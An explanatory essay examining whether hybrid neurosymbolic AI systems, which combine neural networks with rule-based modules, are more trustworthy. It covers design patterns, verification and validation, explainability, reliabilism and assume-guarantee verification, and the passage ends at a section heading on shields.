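# Are Hybrid Neurosymbolic AI Systems More Trustworthy? The Argument from Separate Modules and the Evidence

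## What a hybrid neurosymbolic system is and what is claimed for it

A hybrid neurosymbolic system is an AI system in which learned modules and symbolic modules pass information to each other. Learned modules, such as neural networks and language models, get their behaviour from training on data. Symbolic modules, such as rule engines, solvers and proof checkers, apply explicit rules, logic or programs to symbols with stated meanings. Researchers have worked on combining the two for more than two decades. Advocates of hybrid systems claim that the division into modules makes a system more transparent, reproducible, predictable and explainable, and therefore more trustworthy.

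The usual case for combining learned and symbolic systems is that each is weak where the other is strong. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) lists the failings of both. Learned systems need very large training sets, carry over poorly to new tasks, ignore prior knowledge and can change their output when the input has hardly changed. They are also opaque, in that it is hard to extract from them a chain of reasons that a person can follow. Symbolic systems cope badly with noise and exceptions, need expensive expert labour to build, and slow down drastically as the number of possible inferences explodes. Some of this is out of date, since a single language model now handles many tasks, but the complaint about opacity still holds, and the claim about trust depends on it most.

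### A car that must stop

A driving example that Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss has all the parts in it. A car must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Its learned module is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs values for "red light" and "pedestrian". Its symbolic module holds one rule:

stop if (red light or pedestrian)

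"Red light" and "pedestrian" are concepts, which are human-named symbols that the learned module predicts and the symbolic module reasons with. The interface is the point where one module's output becomes another's input. In this case, it is where the network passes the pair of values to the rule.

Networks usually output probabilities. Suppose the network gives 0.7 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". A simple symbolic module rounds these at 0.5 and concludes that there is a red light and no pedestrian, so the car stops. A probabilistic module computes the probability that at least one of the two is present. If they are independent, this is 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, and another rule must set how high the probability has to be before the car brakes. The hybrid approach doesn't require independence; as Marra and colleagues point out, the designer chooses to assume it. At a crossing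 the assumption is doubtful, because people tend to walk when the cars have a red light.

*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021), the paper that put forward the claim about trust, sets three requirements for a symbol. It must designate an object, a class or a relation in the world. It must be able to combine with other symbols by formal rules. And there must be operations that turn symbols into new symbols, which also designate something. By this definition "red light" is a symbol, but a camera image of a traffic light is only data, because no rule can take it as a premise, however accurate it is. The first requirement is the delicate one, since a network can learn to output "red light" for something else and still produce the right decisions (a reasoning shortcut).

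### How designers arrange the modules

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrid neurosymbolic systems into six types in a 2020 lecture, and van Bekkum and colleagues described more than fifteen patterns. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways of coupling a language model with rules. Four arrangements are enough to assess the claim about trust. They differ in whether separate modules still exist at run time, when training is over and the system is in use.

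In a **network-then-reasoner** system, such as the car, a neural network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic program, also works this way. In its best-known demonstration, a network recognises handwritten digits and the program adds them. Handschuh and colleagues apply the design to documents. A language model reads a contract and proposes facts, and a rule admits a fact only if the supporting quotation occurs in the text. Both modules are present at run time, and an engineer can read what passes between them.

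**Reasoner that calls a network.** A symbolic program controls the system and calls the network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the classic example. It searches a tree of legal positions, using networks to estimate how good a position is and which moves are worth exploring. A car built this way would list its possible manoeuvres and use a network to score each one. The modules are separate, but the network passes on only a score, and the grounds for that score remain inside the network. In other systems the network controls the symbolic program, as when a language model calls a calculator or a solver. Those modules are also separate, but the result depends on which tool the model picks and how it uses the answer.

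In a **proposer-then-checker** system, a learned module produces a candidate and a symbolic module accepts or rejects it. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, proposes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker tests every step. In the car, a network would propose an action and a checker, which engineers call a shield, would block any action that breaks the rule. Both modules run whenever the system does. The checker verifies the output but not how the system arrived at it. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, note that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular intermediate result. A car shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the car perceives.

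**Rules used only in training.** Training a network means adjusting it to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Designers can add a penalty for breaking a rule:

total loss = error on the data + λ × degree to which the outputs break the rule

The factor λ sets how much weight the rule gets relative to the data. For the car, the penalty would grow whenever the network gave high probability to both "pedestrian" and "drive on". After training, the rule remains only as an influence on the network's internal settings. Such a penalty allows trade-offs and, as Marra and colleagues stress, does not guarantee that future outputs will obey the rule. It also leaves no symbolic step to inspect at run time. An argument from separate modules therefore does not apply to these systems, even though researchers count them as neurosymbolic.

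The boundaries between the types are not sharp. The 2021 catalogue lists AlphaGo as a learned abstraction followed by reasoning. In Kautz's scheme, as summarised in *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020), AlphaGo is a loosely coupled symbolic problem solver, while DeepProbLog belongs to a different type. The category is also very wide. Van Bekkum and colleagues define a hybrid system as any combination of their building blocks other than plain machine learning (train a model on data, then apply it) and plain symbolic inference. Evidence that a proof checker makes a mathematics system dependable therefore gives little reason to trust a skills database or a robot, unless someone shows that the same mechanism is at work in them.

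### The claim

The five people who wrote the 2021 paper worked at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, and at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They mainly presented a diagram language, or "boxology", that uses boxes for data and models and ovals for processes. They made their claim about trust in a single paragraph introducing two use cases. Trust in AI systems, they wrote, emerges from factors "such as transparency, reproducibility, predictability and explainability". They argued that a hybrid system consists of communicating modules, and that insight into the modules and their dependencies is essential. In their view, specifying and verifying each component and the interactions between components then permits "a system-wide validation of expected behaviour".

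In that paragraph, the authors credit both the division into modules and the method of documenting it, since they also wrote that using their approach can increase trustworthiness. Either can exist without the other, since a team can draw a careful diagram of a system with only learned parts or build a hybrid without ever specifying it.

The paragraph does not define its four factors, and other writers use the words in more than one sense. Transparency is best defined as how well people can inspect a system's parts and what passes between them. An engineer who inspects the car's system can read "red light 0.7, pedestrian 0.2" at the interface between its modules, which is more than a single network that turns pixels into braking commands would show.

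Explainability is how far a person can get a correct and usable reason for a particular output, such as "the car stopped because of a red light". The reason is faithful if it reports the computation that produced the output. Including a symbolic module does not ensure faithfulness. In one pattern that van Bekkum and colleagues describe, a network makes the decision, and a reasoner then takes the input and the answer and constructs a justification from background knowledge. They warn that such a justification is "unrelated to the inner workings" of the network. In the car example, the explanation is faithful to the rule that produced the stop, but it does not explain how the network came to output "red light".

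In the narrow sense, reproducibility means repeatability, where the same system gives the same output when someone runs it again on the same input. In the wider sense, it also means that other people can obtain a reported result for themselves. Rule engines are normally repeatable, but connecting one to a language model that picks its words partly at random does not make the language model repeatable. Handschuh and colleagues do get repeatable runs from their hybrids by storing every answer the language model gives and replaying it when the identical request comes up again. This is sound engineering, but the repeatability comes from the stored answers rather than the rules, since one could do the same with a language model on its own.

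Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do or when it will fail. Anyone who knows the values at the interface can predict whether the car will stop, but someone who knows only the street must first predict which values the network will produce.

### Verification, validation and trust

Verification means showing that a system meets a written specification, while validation means showing that it does what its users need, which the specification may leave out. The car's symbolic module is quick to verify because two yes-or-no concepts give only four possible inputs, and one can check that the car stops in the three where it should. This check would not reveal that the network had failed to detect a pedestrian, or that the designers had written no rule for cyclists.

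The argument in the 2021 paragraph goes from verified components to a validated system. On a weak reading, it claims that knowing what each part does makes it easier to find out whether a system suits its users, which is true. On a strong reading, it claims that a system will behave as people want if its parts and their interactions are verified, which does not follow. Marra and colleagues note that a model may provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended, if the specification captures the wrong thing or the symbols do not carry their intended meaning. They also list as an open research problem when guarantees for single components extend to the whole system.

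The same paragraph also slides from trustworthiness to trust. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, whereas a system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a given task. A passenger who sees the message "stopping for red light" may come to trust a car that misreads one light in fifty, and another passenger may distrust an excellent car because it displays no messages. Transparency and explanations could therefore raise trust without making a system more trustworthy, or improve a system that people still distrust. An experiment in which users report how much they trust a system measures their trust, while a count of the system's failures is evidence about its trustworthiness.

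An official list gives some idea of what the four factors leave out. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now under revision, gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
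- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept in check

Transparency and explainability are on both lists. Reproducibility and predictability are not among the NIST headings. The nearest is reliability, which NIST defines, following an international standard, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This is a stronger requirement, since a car that drives through every red light is repeatable and predictable, and can be transparent as well, but does not perform as required. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics, and it warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate. None of the four factors in the 2021 paragraph requires the system to be correct. Only the sentence on verification and validation addresses correctness, so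 the case for trustworthiness depends heavily on that sentence.

NIST does not fully separate trust from trustworthiness either. It calls trustworthiness "a social concept", tied to the organisations that build and use a system, and it leaves the thresholds for trustworthiness to human judgement. On that view, no arrangement of modules could by itself determine whether a system is trustworthy.

### Where "communicating modules" came from

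Van Bekkum and colleagues (2021) cite a survey by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, published a few months earlier, for the idea that a hybrid system consists of communicating modules. They present it as a recommendation that the trained network and the logic should "become communicating modules of a hybrid system". In the survey, the phrase describes a particular technique, Logic Tensor Networks, which translate logical statements into the loss function and so use rules in training. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb presumably spoke of modules because the logic stays outside the network's own structure and a user can query the trained network to see whether it satisfies a given statement. Still, the technique is an odd source for a claim about parts that one can specify and verify one by one. Van Bekkum and colleagues' own catalogue places Logic Tensor Networks under learning with prior knowledge.

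D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also regarded the question as open. They wrote that whether to have modules that communicate, or to translate logic into the network in a more integrated way, "should be at the centre of the debate in the next decade". They leaned towards modularity, which they called fundamental to any computing system, and argued in its favour that a knowledge base offers a proof history that explains the outcome in an individual case. However, they also reported that when researchers extracted rules separately from each layer of a stacked network, the loss of accuracy could compound from layer to layer, which suggested that the knowledge in the network was less modular than its design.

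### What the early papers offer in support

The first of the two use cases in the 2021 paper is software that matches job vacancies with CVs by skill. People built an ontology of skills, a structured vocabulary of the field. The system turns the vacancy texts and the ontology into vectors of numbers and trains a neural network on both to learn which sentences of a vacancy mention which skill. For a new vacancy, the network predicts the most probable skill, and the ontology supplies a more understandable description of it. Before the boxology, the project had a large picture of boxes, arrows and terms in which processes and data were hard to tell apart and the types of model were not explicit. Van Bekkum and colleagues call the new diagram "better readable". With it, the team could discuss the large blocks or look into a single one, and think about what to add or replace later.

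The other use case is a robot that must choose its best next action. One network detects objects in the camera image, another tracks them through time, and an expert has written an ontology of the robot's world. The system uses the tracks and the ontology to derive rules about what will happen next, and combines these rules with the detected objects to select an action. Drawing the system as a diagram helped the designers work out the detailed flow of the process and see that the detector and the tracker have the same structure.

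These are real benefits for a design team, but they are the authors' own impressions of their own diagrams. The paper does not report a measurement of trust or reliability, a comparison with a purely learned version, or a verified component for either system. It leaves formal verification of components, patterns and systems to future work, which first requires a logic for composing and checking patterns. The hope that hybrid systems "will become better explainable, responsible, reliable and predictable" is also part of the plans for future work.

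In a companion paper, *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors* (2021), Meyer-Vitali, Mulder and de Boer extended the diagrams to people, robots and software agents that work together. Their main example is a factory in which software agents for the machines bid for jobs. They conclude that, with explicit components and interactions, hybrids of this kind are "expected to become more transparent, explainable and verifiable", and they explain "verifiable" in brackets as predictable and reproducible. "Expected" is accurate, because the paper contains diagrams but no test. The explanation of "verifiable" is less accurate, since a system can be predictable and reproducible without meeting any specification.

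*Standardizing Knowledge Engineering Practices with a Reference Architecture* (2024) reports that a later survey of systems found 11 of the 15 patterns in the initial catalogue, along with 33 new ones. It describes the diagram notation as still largely in flux and meant for experts. Handschuh and colleagues found that earlier catalogues had been validated by checking their coverage of the literature, redrawing published systems and listing known uses. These checks can show that a notation fits the systems people build, but not whether those systems deserve trust.

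### The claim since 2021

Later writers have mostly repeated the claim as a goal. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (2024), a literature review, gives "more reliable models with enhanced transparency and reproducibility" as the objective of modular hybrids. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) focuses on users instead, claiming that symbols people understand give them a common language with the machine, and that better interpretability "can positively influence users' trust". This last claim is about users' attitudes, and it could be true even if the system itself were no better.

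Not everyone in the field wants separate modules. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a GPT-3-era news feature in Communications of the ACM, Asim Munawar of IBM called hybrids of distinct neural and symbolic systems "not the right approach" and preferred networks in which the neural and symbolic parts are the same. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected any special mechanism for symbols and regarded explainability as a "non-issue". Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin took the other side, using bank transfers as an example. The sum that leaves one account must arrive in another, and he wanted the system to guarantee this "even if it has neural nets in it".

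The most recent full statement is by Chiatti and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes van Harmelen, ten Teije, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb. They argue that combining machine learning with formal reasoning is crucial for reliable and ultimately trustworthy systems, and they count AlphaGo, AlphaProof and language models with tools among the successes. Their treatment is qualitative, as they acknowledge, and still lacks formal definitions and metrics. They also warn, as the 2021 paragraph did not, that industrial AI systems already consist of modules, which engineers typically design and optimise independently. The resulting pipelines have "no formal guarantees on overall behavior", errors spread from one module to the next, and problems arise at the interfaces. Chiatti and colleagues recommend building sound symbolic reasoning into the learned components, with verifiable constraints on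 the outputs.

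## The argument that separate modules are easier to check and explain

The 2021 paragraph by van Bekkum and colleagues compresses an argument into a few sentences. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system divides into modules at interfaces whose contents people can read.
2. Each module has its own specification.
3. Engineers can check each module against its specification.
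4. Engineers can also specify and check how the modules interact.
5. Therefore, engineers can validate the behaviour of the whole system.

The paragraph's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the separate specifications together amount to what users want from the whole system.

### The stopping car, step by step

The car's interface is readable because it was designed to carry two named numbers, "red light 0.7" and "pedestrian 0.2". An engineer could instead split a driving network at a layer that passes on several hundred unnamed numbers, which a person could not read. Naming the numbers also doesn't ensure that each name matches what its number represents. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* calls the problem of tying symbols to what they stand for "far from being solved".

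The rule's one-line specification is to stop whenever either value is true. The network's specification is much harder to write. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so it has to be statistical. Suppose it requires that, on city streets in daylight, the network misses at most one in 1,000 red lights and one in 1,000 pedestrians, and that it falsely reports each of them at most once in 1,000 clear scenes.

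Four cases are enough to check the rule, but checking the network takes thousands of labelled images. To support "at most one miss in 1,000" with 95% confidence, the network has to detect the red light in about 3,000 red-light images without a miss. The result then holds for scenes like those in the sample.

The interaction between the modules also needs a specification. Both values must come from the same image, arrive in time and in the agreed order, and count as true above 0.5. If a programmer swaps the two values, the car's stated reason for stopping will be wrong whenever only one of them is true. A test of the car's braking would never find this fault, because "or" is symmetrical and the car still stops wherever it should.

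Under these conditions, the conclusion follows for single images. In scenes with a red light, the car gets the command to stop at least 999 times in 1,000, and the same holds for scenes with a pedestrian. In clear scenes it stops needlessly at most twice in 1,000, since a false report of either a red light or a pedestrian is enough to stop it. Neither bound assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. The argument works here because information flows one way, through a single interface, into a very simple rule.

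Specifying how reliable a network should be over a whole journey is harder than specifying it for a single image. A network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat will probably miss them again a moment later, so two misses in a row are more likely than the one in a million expected if misses were independent. The specification did not mention this dependence between images. Interactions in larger systems are even harder to specify. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues, who expect explicit components to make systems easier to verify, also write that interactions between agents may lead to emergent behaviour, which no single agent has. In their factory, every machine could bid for jobs exactly as specified while the factory as a whole fell behind.

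The four factors of trust depend on different parts of the argument. Transparency depends only on the readable interface. A pedestrian can predict what the car will do only if the network meets its specification on that street and the modules interact as planned, so predictability depends on nearly all of the argument.

Repeatability, the narrow sense of reproducibility, follows from the premises only if the specifications require it. They must also fix the order of messages, because two repeatable modules that run at their own speeds can together give different results from one run to the next if the rule sometimes reads an old value. Explainability requires the readable interface and correct interactions. It also requires that the module supplying the reason helped to produce the output, a condition missing from the list.

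### Three claims that are often merged

Advocates tend to conflate three possible benefits: those of having modules at all, of having a symbolic module, and of having a symbolic module determine the final output. A system can have any one of these benefits with little or none of the others.

Suppose a second neural network replaces the car's rule, taking the values for "red light" and "pedestrian" and outputting a braking command. The pipeline is now all neural, but the interface between its modules is still readable. After an accident, an engineer can see whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner failed to respond to the detection, and can replace one without rebuilding the other. These advantages come from dividing the system, not from using logic. Meyer-Vitali and Mulder (2024), in *Human-AI Engineering for Adults*, list modularity, like human oversight, as one of five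 pillars of AI engineering in general.

A rule has the added benefit that people can read it and reason about it. In the car example the gain is small, because an engineer can also run the neural planner on all four combinations of the two yes-or-no concepts. With 30 such concepts there are more than a billion combinations, but a solver can often prove that a set of rules has some property without trying them all. Engineers can also prove properties of neural networks, but Chiatti and colleagues note that such guarantees often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

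A symbolic module does not always control the outcome. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a business platform in which an ontology determines what a language model can read and which tools it can use. The platform does not check the model's output against the same definitions, so an agent "can receive perfect context yet emit constraint ...".

Another approach gives a separate module the final decision. In *GURU*, a paper from the company MSBAI, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and a validated physics program or similar reference then decides. They reject using a learned model's confidence in itself as a check because "it shares every blind spot of the model it is judging".

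Their design extends an older one, the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex, unverified one approaches the edge of safe operation. Simplex depends on engineers being able to verify the simple controller and on that controller being independent of the component it supervises. Making the controller symbolic helps with verification but does not make it independent.

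A component with the final say can provide only a limited guarantee. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which also lets a language model propose and a policy engine decide, describes the guarantee as limited by what the policy can express and how well the system can verify the policy engine's inputs. If a car's network misses a pedestrian and outputs "pedestrian 0.2", a shield that relies on that output will not prevent a collision. A shield with its own radar might, which would make the car safer even if the rest of it were a single network with almost no transparency.

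### Reasons constructed after the decision

One design pattern in the 2021 catalogue fails the missing condition on explanations. In this pattern, which Van Bekkum and colleagues call "rational reconstruction", a reasoner justifies a network's answer after the fact. One system they cite used large knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, to justify patterns that a learning system had found in Google Trends data.

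Suppose a single network turns camera images into the command "stop". A reasoner receives the command, finds a traffic light on the map and displays "stopping for red light". But the network may have reacted to the brake lights of the car in front. Usually nobody would notice the difference, but if the car in front drove through a red light, a passenger who relied on the message would wrongly expect their own car to stop.

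This system has two modules, a readable label between them, and a reasoner that engineers could verify completely, but it satisfies the premises only on a quick reading. The learned model has already made the decision by the time the reasoner outputs a symbol. The catalogue classes the pattern as a special case of the one that covers AlphaGo, where symbolic search chooses the move. Both diagrams show a learned model feeding a reasoner, which outputs a symbol. Handschuh and colleagues list the direction of control among the things that the original boxes and arrows cannot express, and they add dashed arrows to show it.

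Some after-the-fact explanations are at least testable. The catalogue mentions a system in which a second network learns from a classifier's inputs and outputs and writes logical formulas about the classifier's general behaviour. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb recommend judging such formulas by fidelity, which measures how closely they agree with the network rather than with the data. They complain that many recent methods have dropped this measure, so an apparently excellent explanation can be "simply wrong". They single out LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model around one prediction, because its explanations may have very low fidelity. Even high fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because a formula can match the network's outputs without describing how the network reaches them. For example, "stop at red lights" and "stop behind stopped cars" are different rules that give the same answer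 at most busy junctions.

The readable step avoids this problem only if the system uses it to produce the output. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) treats symbolic components as checkpoints in this sense and requires them to be causal. A tester can check for this by changing a value. Changing "red light" from 0.7 to 0 in the original car makes it drive on, whereas editing the justification in a rational reconstruction doesn't change what the car does.

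Network-then-reasoner systems, reasoners that call a network and proposer-then-checker systems all pass this test, but only for the part of the decision that the symbolic module makes. Even that part can be partly opaque. For example, NLProlog uses text similarity to help build proofs, so its readable proof steps contain opaque similarity scores. Systems that use rules only in training fail because they have no symbolic step to change.

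### Loose and tight coupling

Researchers who favour hybrid systems disagree about how separate the modules should be. In a loosely coupled system, modules pass each other their finished outputs. In a tightly coupled one, designers build the symbolic reasoning into the same computation as the network. They usually make this reasoning differentiable, meaning that a small change in any value has a calculable effect on the result, so training can adjust the network according to errors in the final output.

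Chiatti and colleagues lean towards tight coupling. They treat each of their RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) as a scale. Assurances range from learned components that need outside validation to components that meet a requirement by construction. Interfacing ranges from internal vectors that are hard to inspect to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings. A system can be far along one scale but not another. For example, users can give AlphaGo new game rules but cannot get an explanation from it of why a move is promising.

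Chiatti and colleagues judge the loosely coupled systems used in industry to be workable but weak on assurances. These systems surround neural networks with "glue code", ordinary scripts that convert, filter and correct what passes between modules. Chiatti and colleagues think companies can ship products without formal methods, but they want to replace some of the scripts, for instance by turning a pre-processing step into a training penalty or a corrective step at the end into a differentiable reasoner, "ideally without sacrificing the engineering benefits of modularity".

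Van Harmelen and ten Teije co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 catalogue, but the new paper hardly reverses their earlier position. It calls for formal design patterns and cites the catalogue for them. It rejects the idea that independently designed modules will combine into a dependable whole, so the dispute mainly concerns the premise about interactions.

Tight coupling has a cost for the premise that each module has its own specification. The car's probabilistic rule gives the probability of a reason to stop as

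P(stop) = r + p − r × p

where r is the network's value for "red light" and p its value for "pedestrian". Take r = 0.7 and p = 0.2 as before, and suppose the training data say only that the car should have stopped. Training then tries to raise P(stop). A small increase in r raises it by 1 − p = 0.8 times that amount, and the same increase in p by only 1 − r = 0.3 times. Training therefore pushes "red light" up harder than "pedestrian", even if the scene had a pedestrian and no red light at all. Separate labels for the two concepts would correct this, but the final output alone does not.

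Some forms of tight coupling enforce rules more strictly than a training penalty does. Chiatti and colleagues also describe layers inside a network that give zero probability to any output that breaks a rule. Such a layer can override the rest of the network without being a separate module.

Handschuh and colleagues take the opposite position. In all thirteen of their patterns, the rules are in control and the language model is a subroutine. They chose this design for accountability, and argue that loose coupling with explicit provenance (a record of where each fact came from) achieves trust and accountability without tight integration. The system stores each of the model's answers as a dated record with its prompt, model and inputs, and a rule determines whether the answer counts.

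Their own list of failures shows how easily this can go wrong. In one hackathon system whose code they inspected, a separate function changed a language model's verdicts before the system applied its rules to them. The function settled some "unclear" verdicts by matching patterns in the text, and it recorded "yes" when the model was unavailable. The system then applied its rules correctly to the altered verdicts. They also describe "decorative checks", which a system computes and stores but never uses.

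Both cases fit the complaint about glue code. They also suggest that provenance and assurance are separate benefits. A complete record helps investigators find out which module produced a wrong value, but it doesn't limit how often that happens. The record may be what matters most for a loan decision that a person can appeal, but for a car it comes too late to prevent an accident. Handschuh and colleagues don't claim that a hybrid is always worth having, since a language model alone did as well in some of their measurements.

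### The CREST argument

Gaur and Sheth (2023) make a different argument in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*. They argue that explainability and safety create trust, that both require consistency and reliability, and that a system needs both data and explicit knowledge to achieve these. They call their framework CREST, for consistency, reliability, explainability and safety, and intend it mainly for health care.

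Consistency in their sense means giving the same answer however a user phrases the question, provided the facts, context and intent are the same. This is stricter than repeatability. A program that stores every answer and replays it for an identical request is repeatable, but may still give opposite advice to two patients who word the same worry differently.

Their evidence is mostly about the faults of language models from that time. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an instruction about honest communication and asked whether sudden panic attacks made the user a bad boyfriend. The answer was undesirable in 6 of 20 runs. One response to a paraphrase of the question told the user that of course they were a bad partner. Twenty runs on one question are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 52%, and the model is long out of date. More importantly, the test did not include a hybrid system, so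 it supports the need for consistency but does not show that symbolic knowledge provides it.

CREST also supports the argument for separate modules less than its name for the approach suggests. It is built mainly from a group of language models, and it uses clinical guidelines and knowledge graphs partly as rewards in training them. Rules used this way influence the system, but they may not be present to check its answers. Gaur and Sheth propose measuring confidence by how much the language models agree, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. They also define reliability as the extent to which a person can trust the content, so the link from reliability to trust is true by definition.

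### The reliabilist objection

Some philosophers of science doubt that people need to see inside a system to be justified in relying on it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, contrasts two views. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reasons to accept that account. On his own view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time.

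Signs of reliability come from outside the particular computation. Durán groups them under technical performance, computer-based scientific practice and the social processes by which communities come to accept a method. He draws a comparison with microscopes, which scientists rely on because their makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate them and other scientists can accept or reject the resulting observations.

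Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not an accident of training. Durán argues that showing which facial measurements produced a verdict would not justify anyone in believing it, because facial traits alone are no basis for calling someone a criminal.

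The example also gives defenders of explanations some support. Durán concedes in a footnote that they could use explanations to discover that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant. An explanation can therefore give people a strong reason to distrust a system even when it gives them no reason to trust it.

Reliabilism implies that a passenger's confidence in the car should rest on tests and driving records, not on the message "stopping for red light". This weakens the case for readable interfaces as a direct source of trust. The rest of the modular argument still stands, because *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) lists four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. If modules make verification easier, they help engineers build and recognise reliable systems, whether or not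 users look inside.

The objection has its own weakness, because being right "most of the time" is a poor standard where a rare error can kill, and it leaves open which situations count. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises reliabilism as frequentist, meaning that it judges a system by how often it has been right. Durán prefers to speak of a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they have occurred yet. The difference matters if a car with a perfect record on dry roads has to drive in snow. To argue that it will also be reliable there, people usually need some idea of how it recognises pedestrians, which means considering its inner workings after all. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also disputes reliabilism as a basis for trust in machine learning.

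### What would count as evidence

Each step of the argument makes a claim that observations can support or undermine.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the interfaces | Changing a value changes the output as its name suggests, and the value matches the scene | Values with familiar names track something else |
| Each module has its own specification | Engineers state error rates and conditions for the learned module before they test it | The only specification is agreement with the training labels |
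| Engineers can check each module | Proofs for the symbolic module, and low error rates for the learned one on new data | Errors rise sharply in conditions that the specification covers |
| Engineers can specify and check the interactions | Deliberate faults, such as late or swapped values, trigger an alarm | Systems fail although every module passes its own tests |
| Engineers can validate the whole | Failure rates calculated from the modules match those of the whole system in use | The whole fails more often than calculated, or the calculation is too slow to finish |

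Even good results in every row would not show which of the three merged claims explains them. Researchers would need comparisons that change one thing at a time. They can test the value of a symbolic module by replacing the rule with a neural planner and keeping the interface the same. They can test the value of the final check by switching it off and counting the failures that get through. They can test the value of using modules by comparing the pipeline with a single network trained on the same data, including the labels for "red light" and "pedestrian". If the network lacked those labels, the pipeline might do better only because it had more information.

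## Mathematical results on checking the whole through its parts

Computer scientists have a standard way to draw conclusions about a whole system from facts about its modules. They call it assume-guarantee reasoning, and they first developed it for finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For a network that feeds a symbolic rule, the argument has three lines:

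1. If the rule's input meets assumption A, the system's behaviour has property P.
2. The network's output always meets assumption A.
3. Therefore, the network and the rule together have property P.

For the car that must stop, P is that the car stops whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. A suitable assumption is that in every such scene at least one of the network's two values is above 0.5. The first line is then easy to check, but the second is hard. A network that reported every pedestrian as a red light would also meet this assumption, so the proof does not rule out a reasoning shortcut.

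### What the network has to get right

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this kind of reasoning for systems with neural networks, and describes finding a usable assumption as the main challenge. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues showed how to compute one automatically. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller made of a few if-then rules uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

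The researchers first left the network out of the analysis. They divided the aircraft's position and heading each into left, centre and right, and confirmed that the controller was safe if every estimate was correct. Then they let the estimates take any value, traced which sequences of estimates could lead to an accident, and excluded those. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption about the network, meaning that the modelled aircraft is safe if and only if the network meets it.

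This assumption allows some mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right. The network may report this correctly, or report that the aircraft is in the centre and pointing right, or that it is on the right and pointing straight ahead. All three estimates make the controller turn left, which is the safe action. Engineers usually lack a specification for the network, and they can use this assumption as one. It is less strict than requiring the correct label every time.

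The method also works at a finer scale. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301, and an ordinary laptop computed the assumption in 82 seconds. This is a benefit of dividing the system, because nobody could have done the same analysis with the network included.

The second line of the argument remains unproved, however. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose checking the assumption while the system runs instead. A monitor receives the network's estimates and detects sequences that violate the assumption. Its check has to be stricter than the original assumption, because the monitor cannot compare the estimates with the aircraft's true position.

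With the monitor in place, the modelled system satisfied both safety requirements. The researchers also used 11,108 images to estimate how often TaxiNet makes each kind of mistake, and calculated the probability that the monitor would detect a violation during a run. This probability approached 1 as runs got longer, even for the more accurate of two versions of the network. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the system can do something safe when the monitor detects a violation, such as stopping, which an aircraft can do on a taxiway but not when it is about to land.

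### Shields

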